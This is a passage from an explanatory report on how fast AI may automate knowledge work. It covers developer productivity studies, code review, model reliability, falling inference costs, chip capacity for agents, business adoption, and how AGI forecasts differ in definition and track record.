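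Merali's participants gained less from AI on tasks that required several steps with other software. AI raised their earnings, including the bonus, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, which was not statistically significant, and by $1.58 a minute on the others. They could use the models only through a simple chat window, without the tools that current agents have, so the result is a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

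### From more code to more software

Companies also need people to review the work, combine it with other work and put it to use. Software is the best place to observe these later stages because developers leave a detailed record on sites such as GitHub. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and their AI use to compare those who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Developers saved 40% more changes to their projects with tools that complete a line of code. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%.

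The increase became smaller at each later stage. Developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. The trade publication LeadDev, drawing on the same study, reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. The two accounts may use different versions of the study or different measures, but in both, most of the extra code did not lead to a new release.

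Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak link, meaning a stage where people limit the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with this elasticity, which gives AI and people equal weight, is

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Raising AI's input to 2.8 (a 180% increase) with the same human effort raises output to only 1.24, and an unlimited amount of AI would raise it to 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but they show how a very large gain in coding can increase releases by only about a quarter. The elasticity describes current working methods, so the limit would no longer apply if agents could test, review and publish software without people.

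Code review is one likely weak point in using AI to write software. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which lets colleagues examine it before it becomes part of the software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, so the 11.8% figure covers only code that somebody chose to examine.

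*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs that lenient review was letting through more faulty code at a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix within a week of an AI-labeled pull request than within a week of another pull request, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which has nothing to do with faults. After adjusting for how busy the developers were, the study found no significant difference in fixes. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers could not see whether a fix concerned the same files as the original pull request, and they counted only fixes by the same developer.

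Faster review would not guarantee that the extra software from developers who adopted AI was useful. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

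## How forecasts of automated knowledge work are made

Forecasts of automation usually start from a date when models will be able to do a kind of work. Employers will keep paying people for that work until the models are also reliable and cheap enough, there are enough chips to run them, and firms have changed how they operate. These conditions can be met years apart, so a correct capability forecast gives only the earliest date when models could replace workers. There is already a small gap of this kind in software, where developers who adopted AI wrote far more code but published only a few more releases.

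### Reliability

Suppose a job has ten steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To finish the job correctly 90% of the time, the model would need 98.95% accuracy per step, and to finish it correctly 99% of the time, about 99.9%. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict 95% accuracy per step but wrongly expect a firm to use the model for the job without supervision.

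People notice many of their own mistakes. If the model caught and fixed half of its errors, its accuracy per step would rise to 97.5% and its success rate on the whole job to 78%. Errors are also rarely independent. If errors occur mostly in cases that a firm can recognize in advance, the firm can give those cases to employees and automate the rest.

Time-horizon forecasts often use a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its horizon at 99% reliability is 1/69 of its horizon at 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do 14-minute tasks with 99% reliability. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take about six doublings, or two years at one doubling every four months. A constant failure rate is a crude assumption, since METR found that models always succeed on some long tasks and always fail on others.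 Even so, the choice of success rate alone can plausibly move a forecast by years.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR had just estimated that the best model's 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, was more than five hours. Bengio and colleagues also listed simple tasks that leading systems still failed, including counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

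### Running cost

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of OpenAI's o3, which reached a certain score on difficult science questions at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

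*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, then estimated how the price of a token changed for models of equal capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Zhu found no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

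Roodman's estimate describes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a given score, and it counts the tokens each model uses. Zhu's describes list prices across the whole market, without discounts. If an agent can do a job today at ten times an employee's cost, its cost would match the employee's in about 11 months at Roodman's rate and in four and a half years at Zhu's. Most firms are probably somewhere in between, because they change models but not every month.

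A task can cost more even when tokens get cheaper, because newer models often write more tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, but that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. An ability that appeared two years ago is therefore cheap, while a new one may be very expensive, though not necessarily for long. According to Roodman's figures, reported in the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fall 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% a quarter two years later.

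Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to finish a fixed set of tests. The data do not establish whether this price fell. Zhu measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to earlier months as well. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest at some level of performance in Roodman's data.

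None of these figures includes the cost of checking the work. If a firm simply tries again whenever the result is poor, and every attempt is equally likely to succeed, an acceptable result costs on average

(cost of running the agent + cost of checking its work) ÷ success rate.

In a hypothetical example, an agent uses five million tokens at $2 per million, an employee spends $30 worth of time checking the result, and 80% of results are acceptable. Each acceptable result costs $50. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall only to $39, because most of it is the employee's time. If the firm instead bought a better model that succeeded 95% of the time but used five times as many tokens at the old price, the cost would rise to $84. Even if the better model's work needed no checking, each acceptable result would cost about $53, so switching would save money only if the model used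 fewer or cheaper tokens.

### Enough chips to run the agents

Even if a model is good and cheap enough for one employer, there might not be enough chips to supply it to all employers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that chips built with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind current coding tools. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains the method. The estimate starts from projected memory shipments because memory limits the production of AI chips. It converts these shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run.

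An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee works. The estimate therefore corresponds to the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less compute.

These totals assume that all the chips run agents, but developers also need chips for research and training. When Li and Bye calculate revenue, they assume that 20% of the chips serve paying customers. That share would support about 7 to 34 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as 28 million to 144 million employees. Delays in building data centers could also leave chips unused after the memory has shipped. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, since agents work faster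 but the quality of their work varies.

Capacity has recently grown faster than the number of chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's AI chips could run 4.6 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier, while their peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory, which agents need because they keep rereading long records of their own work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on ixbt.com, notes that the 4.6-fold figure is theoretical. In a check with one model, a GB300 reached about half the calculated speed. Growth should also slow, because the GB300 can run about eight times as many agents as the older H200, while Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 only 2.2-fold.

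Demand may be growing faster still. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Token counts overstate the load on chips, because more than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text that the model had already processed. Reusing that text takes much less computation, though it still takes up memory. The data also come from only one platform.

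Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that if demand for compute exceeded supply, the price of frontier models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Smaller models improve quickly, and Epoch AI found in June that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A shortage would therefore mainly delay the automation of jobs that only the newest models can do.

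Developers could also end up with more agents than customers want. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the computing to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Developers would then have to cut prices, use more chips for research or leave some idle, and the number of firms that had found work for the agents would limit automation.

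### Adoption by firms

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of American businesses. The share that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, and an S-shaped curve fitted to the same two figures gives a little over three years. Two data points are very little evidence for either estimate. A business also counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents run a whole department.

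Large companies are further ahead with AI agents. Tom's Hardware reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large organizations said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This could mean that benefits take time to appear, or that companies are expanding projects that do not yet raise profits. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as "scaling", so their answers partly reflect how managers like to describe their companies.

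AI may be reducing employment among people starting their careers. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. One explanation is that firms give AI the simple tasks they used to give beginners, while experienced employees check the results. Firms may also have reduced hiring in these occupations for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or earlier overhiring, and observational data cannot fully separate these causes.

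Adoption also differs greatly between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A forecast of when the world will automate an occupation therefore covers countries that could do so many years apart.

### What forecasters mean by automation

Public forecasts of advanced AI range from 2028 to the next century, partly because they cover different events. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI. The question about "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a form of the Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass a harder Turing test,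 score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car. Neither question's criteria include job losses or use of the system by firms.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about a much more demanding milestone. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring 2026 survey, the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, so the chance of reaching the milestone by then is roughly 40%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasts, gave a median date of 2047 when asked the same question.

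In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

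| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder set, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
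| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Developers tend to give earlier dates, often for milestones in AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. These people see unreleased models and know their companies' plans, but they also have to persuade investors that the spending will pay off.

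The AI Impacts results show how much wording matters. The forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should not have been later, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The researchers were probably thinking of different things when they read "task" and "occupation", perhaps because an occupation brings to mind a whole person with responsibilities and colleagues. Differing views about scaling cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions to researchers at random.

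Forecast dates differ less when the milestone is held fixed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder were two years apart. Whitfill and colleagues projected that a slowdown in computing would delay a one-month time horizon by four years, or by seven at 80% reliability. The median dates of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters were three years apart, although disagreement within each group was much larger.

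The dates before 2030 are for coding, AI research or a set of tests, while those after 2045 are for nearly all intellectual work, so definitions seem to explain most of the gap. People who agree on the milestone still disagree about scaling. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. These surveys capture little disagreement about adoption, since most of the questions ask what AI will be able to do. Disagreement about adoption would probably add many years of uncertainty to a forecast of employment.

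### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a test of competition math problems. The forecasters predicted a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results again suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

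Researchers' long-range forecasts have also changed quickly. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The revision followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and suggests that the researchers had not expected such models so soon. The current medians may change again.

Predictions about jobs have more often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs became good at recognizing many conditions in medical images, but hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists a decade later. The job also involves unusual cases, conversations with other doctors and legal responsibility for the diagnosis, which image recognition tests don't measure.

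In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic, which is probably one of the companies most eager to use such tools, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. He was right about the direction but too early, even for his own company. His forecast of entry-level job losses allows up to five years, until 2030, so it is too soon to judge.
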